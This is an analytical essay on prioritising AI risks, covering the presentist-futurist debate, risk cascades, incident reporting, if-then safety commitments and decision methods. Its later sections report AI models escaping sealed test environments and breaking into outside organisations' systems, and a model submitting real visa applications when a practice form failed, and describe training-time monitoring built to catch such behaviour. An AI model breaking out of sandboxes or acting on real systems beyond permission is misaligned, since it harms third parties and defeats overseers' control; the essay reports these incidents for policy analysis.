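Baum calls the two camps "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to AI that could radically transform the world. Baum admits this is a generalisation, since some experts support both claims.

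Presentists can point to evidence from existing systems. Researchers can count how often a scoring system misjudges defendants, change the system and count again, but they can't yet test a safeguard on a superintelligent machine. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, arguing that nobody can work productively on a problem so remote.

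Present harms also have identifiable victims, who can describe what happened to them and say whether a remedy helped. Somebody can usually be held responsible, too. A company sold the scoring software and a court used it, so a judge or legislature can make them stop or pay. If no one does, other companies have little reason to be more careful.

Presentists also ask whose suffering counts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy people in the global North for trying to minimise future suffering while ignoring actual suffering. Kenya had disinformation wars before modern chatbots appeared, and according to the article, such harms are likely to fall much more heavily on the global South. Ranking harms globally by size of loss could miss this, because losing $1,000 hurts a poor family far more than a rich one.

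Futurists point out that, with about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average. Baum traces their wider argument to the principle that all lives count equally, which arguably includes future lives, and there could be many more of those than there are people alive today. Many people oppose racial bias because of the same principle, yet some futurists treat today's racial bias as a minor issue because they expect its long-term effects to be small.

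Irreversibility strengthens the futurists' case. A court can replace a biased scoring system and release people it has wrongly imprisoned, though it can't give them back the lost years. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Dafoe and Russell see the danger in deploying something more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, since those people may not be able to predict its behaviour or undo the results. Waiting for the kind of evidence that presentists can offer for present harms is therefore risky.

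The futurists' calculation is only as reliable as its smallest number, the estimate of how much a project reduces the risk. If a safety project is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, for instance by helping a company build powerful AI sooner, its expected benefit may be zero, however many lives are at stake. The presentists' difficulty is that proving a harm exists doesn't show that it is large or that money would reduce it.

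Prunkl and Whittlestone think the tension between extreme harms and certain ones is perhaps the main cause of the divide. But they think researchers can find high-stakes subjects that are close enough to current trends for useful work. AI-enabled cyberattacks seem to have become one by late 2026, since they could do enormous damage and there is now plenty of evidence about them.

### Moral and practical reasons for preferring the near

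Some people prioritise present harms for moral reasons. They believe that they owe more to people alive today than to those who will live later, or that helping the worst off should come first, and no forecast can refute these views. Other reasons are practical, such as understanding present problems better and having a better chance of solving them, and these can change with the evidence. Ng's comparison with Mars was much stronger in 2015 than it is now, because researchers can now study AI agents that have departed from their instructions.

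People often have both practical and moral reasons for putting a present harm before a later one, and don't separate them. To tell them apart, they can imagine knowing as much about the later harm as about the present one, and being able to do as much about it. Their reasons were practical if they would then treat the two harms equally, and at least partly moral if they would still put the present harm first.

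The effect of a moral preference for preventing earlier harms depends on how far away the later harms are. If someone discounts harms at 3% a year simply because they happen later, a death in *t* years counts as 1 / 1.03^*t* of a death today.

| Time until the death | Weight compared with a death today |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.86 |
| 30 years | 0.41 |
| 200 years | 0.003 |

Under this preference, about 370 deaths in a catastrophe two centuries away would count the same as one death today, so the preference almost entirely determines how much that catastrophe matters. It makes very little difference for a catastrophe five years away, when most of the victims would be people who are alive now. A planner who expects extreme outcomes soon can therefore set aside much of the philosophical argument about future generations.

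Giving priority to the worst off, by contrast, doesn't depend on timing. Prunkl and Whittlestone observe that it usually leads people to work on fairness and social justice. But it could also support work on extreme risks, since a catastrophe might leave its survivors worse off than almost anyone is today.

### Attempts at reconciliation

Baum proposes a different division, between people who develop AI for its own sake and people who want it to benefit society. On this view, presentists and futurists who care about society are allies who disagree about which effects to emphasise. They could work together to persuade more AI researchers to care about the consequences of their work, find technical methods that make any AI safer, and build expertise in government. Baum would often start with near-term issues because they interest more researchers and officials. Baum expects the habits people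 form to last until more advanced AI arrives.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, also consider it a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected. They advise people with long-term concerns to pay attention to the short term, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could affect long-term outcomes. People with short-term concerns could in turn use the forecasts and contingency plans of those focused on the long term.

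Baum later looked for common ground between people focused on near-term AI and those focused on long-term AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* summarises the hypothesis that AI in an intermediate period matters to both groups. Of the four areas it examines, government institutions support the hypothesis well because they tend to last. The attention some military organisations already pay to advanced AI also supports it. For collective action and companies' development of AI, it remains unclear whether medium-term events will shape what comes later.

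These proposals are most useful where one piece of work helps both camps. They are less helpful to a funder who must choose between a legal clinic for people harmed by biased software and a study of superintelligence, because goodwill between the two groups does not increase the funder's budget.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many presentists go further and say that warnings about extinction do harm by drawing attention away from present problems. Crawford made this complaint in 2016, and a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Britain's House of Lords has warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

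Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in total. Participants read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

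Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If the distraction claim were right, headlines about extinction would have made people less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms after existential headlines |
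|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | Capability up 0.18 on a five-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36 on ten-point scales |
| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | Capability up 0.12 on a five-point scale; impact up 0.11 and likelihood up 0.07 on ten-point scales |

Only the February increase was clearly significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The May fall in perceived impact, the one result that supports the distraction claim, narrowly missed the usual standard for significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. It did not recur in June. The plausible range for June runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely for the people and questions in that experiment.

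The gap between May and June is larger than chance would usually produce. In May, half of the participants were British, and each participant rated only one statement about immediate harms instead of all of them. Either difference might explain the gap. Still, the three experiments together give little reason to think that headlines about extinction make the public care less about present harms. In the June experiment, people in every group considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

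*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* draws a broader conclusion, citing the experiments as proof that the claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is right that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A rating scale leaves out limited resources, the constraint that matters most to planners. A foundation officer can rate both bias and extinction at nine out of ten and still have only one grant to award. The participants were also members of the public who had read five headlines, whereas ministers and funders may hear the same warnings for years from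 people they know.

The best evidence about governments and companies is what they have done. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument step by step and finds it largely unsupported. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which a company concerned only with the distant future would not have done.

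Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible. For example, someone worried about present harms may give priority to removing bias from training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves little. The paper's seven authors include Prunkl and someone who works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. The paper's examples show that politicians did not ignore present harms, but they can't establish whether politicians would have done more about them if nobody had been talking about extinction.

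That would require a comparison over time or between countries. A decline in public interest in extinction risk may have made one possible. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on from extinction to using AI for work, school and birthday parties. If the distraction claim is true of institutions, grants and committee time for present harms should have grown as interest in extinction declined, after allowing for other changes. Researchers could check this in funders' accounts and parliamentary records.

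### Whether the labels still fit in late 2026

When the two camps formed, most people expected the extreme outcomes to be decades away. In Nautilus, Ord cites a 2016 survey in which top AI researchers on average gave AI an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. None of Etzioni's respondents expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived when that period ended in March 2026.

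Many people who fear extreme outcomes now give much earlier dates. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, questioned Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, under a headline about total AI domination in 2027. Kokotajlo has since moved to a later date. Irving's range of two to ten years is similarly short.

For people with these views, "long-term" is the wrong word, because someone who fears an AI takeover in 2030 has a shorter horizon than someone who worries that biased software will deepen inequality until 2060. Either label also assumes a forecast, and people disagree about whether a takeover will happen soon, much later or never. It is clearer to name the ability an AI would need and estimate separately when it will arrive.

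The dates have changed, but presentists still doubt that the extreme outcomes are plausible, and futurists still think that even a modest chance of them outweighs most other problems. So "near-term" and "long-term" now refer mainly to how certain and how extreme the risks are, although the words suggest time.

Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI and public policy, fits neither camp. On 13 September, in *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*, Bryson (2026) listed what she considered the real risks of the following six months. They included the American congressional elections, which she feared the president might steal, and his support for territorial expansion by powerful countries. She also listed existing crises, such as extreme inequality, environmental damage and several genocides. She thinks "AI" is a poor name for these problems, and that they mostly need better government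 and economic policy.

Bryson's list includes harms that are both immediate and extreme, whereas immediate harms are usually treated as small. War and genocide are happening now, are well documented, and don't depend on advanced AI. Bryson accepts that AI has effects, and credits modern computing with large advances in medicine, solar energy and logistics. She rejects the idea that AI will "launch" within the six months, but doesn't define the word. If it means that AI begins to improve itself without human help, people can check the forecast in March 2027, but if it means some looser kind of acceleration, they may disagree about whether it has already happened.

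Bryson also objects to the British government spending £100 million a year on AISI, which she describes as money for technology lobbyists. That description is hard to reconcile with the institute's published work, such as the five months it spent building Zero Energy and its blunt report on how easily OpenAI's models broke in. But her objection to the cost is reasonable, and sorting AI risks by date can't resolve it, because the alternatives she has in mind are not on a list of AI risks.

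## Risks that cause one another and measures that serve several

A planner who sorts AI risks into time windows assumes that each risk has its own date and can be dealt with separately. Both assumptions can fail. Once a baby can crawl, the stairs, the fireplace and the cupboard of cleaning products all become dangerous in the same week, and one playpen protects against all three. Parents who worked through the dangers one at a time might never buy a playpen, because a gate is better for the stairs, a guard for the fire and a lock for the cupboard.

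### When one risk brings another forward

The Longterm Wiki's activation model allows for some interaction between risks through a table of cascades, in which one risk sets off or speeds up another. In one entry, autonomous cyber weapons bring forward by one to three years an authentication crisis, in which people can no longer tell what is real. The effect is plausible. People often trust a message because it comes from a colleague's account, and an attacker who has broken into that account can send a fake from it.

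The model gives a 60% chance that the authentication crisis is active by 2027 and an 80% chance by 2030. If cyber weapons bring these dates forward by three years, the chance for 2027 rises to 80%. If they bring them forward by one year, it rises to about 67%, assuming the probability increases linearly between 2027 and 2030.

This is correct only if the 60% leaves out the effect of cyber weapons. The model gives a 75% chance that the cyber risk is active by 2027, so a forecaster estimating the authentication crisis may already have included that effect in three out of four possible cases. The table shows the difference this makes, assuming cyber weapons add the full 20 points whenever they arrive.

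| Chance of an authentication crisis by 2027 | If the 60% leaves out the effect | If the 60% includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Without cyber weapons | 60% | 45% |
| With cyber weapons | 80% | 65% |
| Overall | 75% | 60% |

The overall figures are weighted averages: 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75, and 0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 45 = 60. The wiki doesn't include the reasoning behind its probabilities, so a reader can't tell which column is right. By late 2026 AI models could build sophisticated exploits unaided. A planner who treats this as the arrival of autonomous cyber weapons should now put the probability of the authentication crisis at 80% or 65%, depending on the column.

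The planner also needs to know whether cyber weapons help to cause the authentication crisis. Better AI models improve both hacking and fakery, so the two risks could arrive together even if neither affects the other. Early cyber weapons would be a reason to expect an early crisis either way, but stopping them would delay the crisis only if they contribute to it. If they do, a defence that lowered the chance of cyber weapons from 75% to 50% would also lower the chance of the crisis by 5 points (0.25 × 20). A planner who considered only the cyber risk would miss this benefit.

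### Losses that are worse together

Separate labels can hide links between risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 24 risks in their Delphi study overlap or interact. For example, AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so adding the expected losses from the two would count some deaths twice.

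Competition between AI developers shared the highest severity score in the study, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 under business as usual. The study defines this risk as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. Most of the damage would therefore come through other risks on the list, so a separate activation date for competition seems to have no clear meaning.

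Correlation between risks also affects how much is at stake. Suppose two disasters each have a 10% chance of happening and each would cause a loss of 100 units. If the losses add up, the expected loss is 20 units, whether or not the disasters tend to happen together. But if both at once would cause a loss of 1,000 units, because each destroys the help people need to recover from the other, the expected loss rises with the chance that they happen together.

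- If the disasters are independent, there is an 18% chance of exactly one and a 1% chance of both. The expected loss is 0.18 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 28.
- If they always happen together, the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.

A planner who estimated each disaster separately would get 20 in both cases.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies similar reasoning to the survival of civilisation. Most writing on existential risk from AI concerns what she calls *decisive* risk, an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A standard example is a superintelligent machine that seizes the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. In an *accumulative* risk, smaller harms build up and weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate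 change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

In her main scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Riots break out among people who no longer trust the news or their governments. Governments facing crises at home can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

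To see how a planner could miss this, suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 100, and five harms each reduce that capacity by 12 (the numbers are invented). Any one of them leaves it at 88, so none looks very dangerous alone. All five leave it at 40, and a cyberattack that causes a shock of 50 is then enough for a collapse. Preventing any one of the five would have left the capacity at 52, just enough to survive. A planner who sorted these risks by date would list five active harms of moderate size and one cyberattack, with no entry for the collapse.

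If Kasirzadeh is right, a present harm that scores low on extremity can still contribute to an extreme outcome. People worried about surveillance and people worried about extinction would then have a reason to fund some of the same work. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue for considering a wider range of ways AI could threaten humanity's survival.

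The main problem for the hypothesis is that humanity has survived every past collapse of a civilisation, and new civilisations have grown up. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

The reply shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent. If anything, the pandemic is evidence that economies recover, since most were growing again in 2021. A collapse would be permanent only if something stopped the survivors from rebuilding, and blackouts and riots would not obviously do that. The wars might, especially if somebody used the scenario's engineered pathogens. But then a decisive weapon would cause most of the damage, and the earlier harms would matter mainly because they made its use more likely.

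Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, about catastrophes in general rather than existential ones. This version largely avoids the objection and is much easier to believe. A planner who accepts only this version could still conclude that harms that look tolerable one by one do serious damage by weakening society's defences.

Either version would be hard to put into practice. Kasirzadeh answers the complaint that accumulating harms are too complex to track by arguing that the complexity is realistic. She calls for a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. But she leaves the critical thresholds for others to work out. Until someone does, a planner can't tell whether society's capacity is closer to 88 or to 52, and supporters of almost any project could claim that theirs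 is the one that will prevent a collapse.

### One measure against three risks

Sorting risks by date can also lead to a poor choice of countermeasure, even if the risks are independent. Suppose a specialised measure cuts one imminent risk by 20%, while a broad measure that costs the same cuts that risk and two later ones by 10% each.

| Risk | Expected loss | Saved by the specialised measure | Saved by the broad measure |
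|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Later | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| Latest | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 240 | 20 | 24 |

A planner who starts by looking for the best way to reduce the most imminent risk will choose the specialised measure because it saves twice as much on that risk, even though the broad measure saves more across all three risks.

The advantage is small, however, and depends on several conditions. To save more than the other measure, the broad measure has to cut each risk by more than 8.3% (20 / 240). If it becomes obsolete before the last risk arrives, it saves only 18, and if it is ready too late for the imminent risk, it saves only 14. If 40 of the losses in the later two rows are also counted in the first, the true total is 200 and both measures save 20. A planner therefore needs evidence that a measure works against each risk, not just a long list of risks that it might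 reduce.

### Keeping model weights secure

Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on an AI model itself can in principle reduce many risks at once, because a single model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development. They did not ask the experts in their study which safeguards would work.

Better security for *model weights*, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, may reduce several risks at once. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the model's safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Good security should therefore help against every kind of misuse that criminals would want the stolen model for.

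The evidence suggests that advanced information security, which includes protecting model weights, helps with some AI risks more than others. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to judge 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors such as digital networks, harm to democracy, weapons and other dangers to public health, and harmful bias. Opinions on information security were mixed. Several experts emphasised its importance for critical infrastructure and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. But one argued that bias is more likely to come from improper use of legitimate models, and another that weaker public models may be good enough for spreading misinformation.

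Several experts also said that the value of this security depends on how much more dangerous private models are than public ones. Open-weight models were recently about four months behind the best models in cyber ability, so a thief might gain only a four-month head start over other criminals. Even that could matter if defenders used the time to fix their software. A developer with an unreleased model far ahead of the public ones has much more to protect. Because it can't get a stolen copy back, it needs good security before the earliest activation window, when the model first becomes dangerous in any of these ways.

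### Reporting incidents

The experts were more positive about incident reporting, which Uuk and colleagues combined with sharing information about security threats. Depending on the risk, between 70% and 91% agreed it would be effective. Several compared it to reporting in aviation, and several wanted companies to report near misses as well as harm.

These percentages measure agreement among experts, not the size of the reduction, so a planner can't use them in place of the 10% in the worked example. The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and only 8% of the participants worked in industry. Some saw reporting as less useful against bias and threats to democracy, and one thought it would work better for separate incidents than for cumulative effects.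 This limitation is serious if Kasirzadeh is right, because the harms she describes may not produce a reportable incident until very late.

Better evidence came in 2026, when one company's report led another to discover incidents of its own. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs to see whether Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the review found three models had broken into the systems of three organisations. This evidence is relevant to cyberattack and the loss of human control, but not to biological weapons or bias.

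In another reported incident, a Claude model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice version failed to load, so the model used the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. After Anthropic's disclosure in October, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and appointed an official to design a process for doing so, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

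New York has gone further and put several risks under one law. From January 2027, its RAISE Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The law covers expert-level help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, loss of control and theft of model weights. Loss of control and theft of weights count as critical incidents only when they result in death or injury, so reporting them can help people learn from a disaster but gives little warning of one.

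Existing rules elsewhere have similar gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that, according to Californian officials, the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The break-in was reportable under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation. Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that future incidents may not be reportable under the Act. So the strongest evidence for incident reporting comes from a company's public disclosure, and it remains unclear how much mandatory reporting adds.

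### Putting the links on a timeline

Supporters of sorting by date can reply that a timeline can show these links. The wiki's table of cascades is a start. A planner could draw an arrow from each risk to the ones it speeds up, and give each countermeasure a bar spanning all the risks it reduces. This is a good answer in principle, and even a rough diagram would make broad measures harder to overlook.

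The difficulty is finding the data. With 33 risks there are 33 × 32 = 1,056 possible arrows, and each needs an estimate of how strong the effect is and how long it takes. Most are probably negligible, so a planner could concentrate on the dozen or so that seem strongest. For each of these, forecasters would have to answer at least three questions, here about the authentication crisis:

1. How likely is it by 2028 if autonomous cyber weapons spread in 2027?
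2. How likely is it if they do not?
3. How likely is it if defenders stop the weapons from spreading but AI progress continues at the same speed?

The first two answers would show how closely the risks are correlated, and the third would help to separate cause from coincidence. But answers to conditional questions need checking against events, because the biosecurity forecasts suggest that people don't always change their estimates as much as they said they would.

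Engineers face a similar problem when they assess the safety of nuclear power stations, so they trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core and estimate the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI that traces harms from a system's abilities to their effects on society and records the assumptions behind every estimate. Engineers know or can model the failure rates of a power station's parts, but modern AI systems are harder to divide into parts, can fail in new ways, and have little historical data.

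Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. This is sensible for rare disasters, but probabilities of 60% and 80% would usually fall in the same band. An assessment using these bands could therefore reveal a link that makes a disaster ten times as likely, but could not confirm that cyber weapons raise the chance of an authentication crisis by 20 percentage points.

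To judge a countermeasure, planners would need to know how often each kind of incident happened before and after it took effect, and what it cost. Incident reports could supply some of this information. If companies had to record the causes of incidents, the reports could also show how often one kind of failure leads to another. New York's incident reports will be of limited use to outside researchers because the state has exempted them from its public records law.

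## Ways to prioritise without relying on dates

Some planners doubt that anyone can predict when AI risks will become active accurately enough to rank them by date. They can prioritise in other ways. They can work first on the risks that would do the most damage. They can prepare a safeguard in advance and put it in place when a specific warning sign appears, as parents might buy a stair gate early and fit it when their baby first gets up on hands and knees. They can also choose measures that are useful whenever a risk becomes active, or measures that reduce the harm if prevention fails.

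Two risks show how the methods differ. Criminals could begin using open-weight models for original attacks on well-protected networks between January and July 2027, if those models keep catching up at their recent pace. The wiki's model puts the risk of people losing control of superintelligent AI in its long-term group. Sorting by date therefore puts the attacks first.

### Ranking by expected harm

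Many organisations follow ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for managing risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, divide the process into five stages, in which an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, identifies what could go wrong, estimates likelihood and consequences, compares the results with its limits, and reduces the risks that exceed them. ISO 31000 defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so Ziosi and colleagues give priority to a related safety guide that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

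The simplest way to rank the risks is to multiply each risk's probability by the loss it would cause. The figures here are invented.

| Risk | Loss if it happens | Chance within 2 years | Expected loss over 2 years | Chance within 10 years | Expected loss over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking with open-weight models | 100 | 60% | 60 | 90% | 90 |
| Loss of control | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 30% | 300 |

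Using probabilities to rank risks requires no activation dates, but the planner has to choose the period the probabilities cover, and that choice can determine the ranking. Hacking ranks first over two years and loss of control over ten. The Delphi study avoided the problem only by using a five-year period for every risk.

Nuclear regulators state some of their limits as rates. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, American operators must show that the chance of reactor failure is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. A hundred reactors running for 40 years add up to 4,000 reactor-years, so if every reactor were exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9999^4000, or about 33%.

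A yearly rate is reasonable for a reactor because its danger changes little from year to year. The chance of losing control of AI could stay near zero for years and then rise steeply, so a single rate would be too high at first and too low later.

Expected harm also leaves out how far anyone can reduce a risk. Suppose the same sum of money would cut the expected harm from hacking by 20% and from loss of control by 1%. Over ten years, it would prevent 18 units of harm from hacking but only 3 from loss of control, even though loss of control has the larger expected harm. Loss of control would come first again only if the money could cut its expected harm by more than 6% (18 / 300). Behrens and Özcan explain that British nuclear regulation takes costs into account by requiring operators to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it achieved.

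Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper foundation. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but AI risk has neither a set of similar past cases nor a precise model. Forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If the ten-year chance of losing control could be anything from 0.3% to 30%, the expected loss in the example is between 3 and 300, so the planner can't tell whether it is above or below the 90 for hacking.

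The objection is strong against precise rankings, but funders still have to judge how likely risks are. A funder who spends nothing on loss of control because nobody can estimate its probability is acting as if that probability were low.

### Preparing a response and waiting for a trigger

A *trigger* is an observable event that people agree in advance will set off a particular response. The idea became common in AI policy as the if-then commitment, which *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out in detail. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or development if they are not ready. Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction.

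1. The developer chooses a "tripwire" capability. Here it is the ability to coach someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a degree, $50,000 and six months but no deep expertise, and the model counts as having the capability if it gives them, say, more than a 10% chance of success.
2. The developer tests for it. A full trial would require somebody to make a weapon, so testers use harmless substitutes or much easier tasks. A model that does badly on biology questions is unlikely to be a good coach.
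3. The developer leaves a margin by acting when tests suggest that a model is close to the tripwire.
4. Once a model has the capability, the developer may release it only if determined users reliably fail to get such help from it. It may store the model only where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it.

People who disagree about dates can still agree on a rule like this, because those who expect the capability next year will expect the safeguards soon, and those who never expect it will think the rule requires little beyond the tests.

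The developer still needs dates to plan the work. Karnofsky suggests that a company predict how many years remain until its models have the capability, then give its teams enough resources to finish the safeguards by then. This is the same calculation as subtracting the lead time from an activation date. Karnofsky also accepts that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, so they would do little about the slow loss of human expertise.

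### What happened to the commitments

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities, and two years later that caution looks justified. He is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, as Karnofsky quotes them, the company could release a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if the score was "high" or below. The April 2025 version replaces these ceilings with a test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal group makes recommendations on this, but OpenAI's leaders can reject them, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

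Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if safeguards were not ready. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

Karnofsky had suggested an escape clause for this problem, which would release a developer from its promise if a rival that was not following similar rules came close to building more capable models. Anthropic did not wait for that to happen. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns of a world in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, but concedes that this "has not yet arisen". The company has kept some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that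 its competitors are doing the same.

Another reason, besides competition, was that Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. By February its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. This uncertainty left the company with a weak case for persuading governments and other developers to act. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later thresholds might also be impossible for one company to build alone.

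If-then commitments have still changed what companies do. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse. OpenAI's framework required it to slow work on Astra in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). These commitments are weaker than laws because companies can rewrite them, but they give staff and outsiders something specific to hold a company to.

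### Missed signals and slow responses

A trigger is useless if nobody is watching for it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what it could do. That mistake both made the model dangerous and left OpenAI unable to notice the danger.

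OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its most capable models. The new system checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word fragment) and is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. In July the agents took three days to get from their first shared folder to Hugging Face's servers, so an alert within 30 minutes could have stopped them if the system had recognised the behaviour and somebody had acted on the warning.

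Models can also improve faster than developers can respond. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs six months to build a safeguard. Up to nine months could then pass between a model crossing the trigger and the safeguard being ready. The faster models improve, the earlier the trigger has to be set, and METR's time horizon can be used to calculate how early.

1. Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so in nine months they double 2.5 times and grow 5.7-fold.
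2. If the danger began at a horizon of 167 hours, the trigger would have to be at about 30 hours (167 / 5.7). The best public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026.
3. At the pace before 2024, about threefold a year, horizons would grow 2.3-fold in nine months, and a trigger at about 73 hours would be early enough.

A planner can't place a trigger well without forecasting the pace of progress, which triggers were supposed to make unnecessary. A planner without such a forecast can set the trigger very early, but will then pay for some safeguards long before anyone needs them.

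### Plans that hold up in many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision making* for problems where people can't agree on probabilities. The planner lists several plans and a wide range of possible futures, often thousands of computer simulations, and works out how each plan does in each future. They then look for the conditions that make a plan fail, improve the plan, and choose one that does acceptably in most of the futures.

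One way to compare plans is by *regret*, the gap between what a plan achieves in some future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved. This example uses invented figures for the harm each plan prevents.

| Plan | If hacking is the main danger | If loss of control is the main danger | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences against hacking | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Research on controlling AI | 10 | 100 | 90 |
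| Better security for model weights | 70 | 65 | 35 |

Security for model weights is fairly close to the best plan in both futures, though it is the best in neither. A planner who wants to avoid large regret will choose it without estimating probabilities. A planner who did estimate them would make the same choice if the chance that hacking is the main danger were between about 37% and 60%.

The choice depends on how much is at stake. If every figure in the loss-of-control column were ten times as large, the greatest regrets would be 800 for hacking defences, 90 for control research and 350 for weight security. The planner would choose control research, which has the smallest figure, even if loss of control were very unlikely. A planner who ignores probabilities therefore gives enormous weight to the worst future on the list and no weight to futures nobody thought of.

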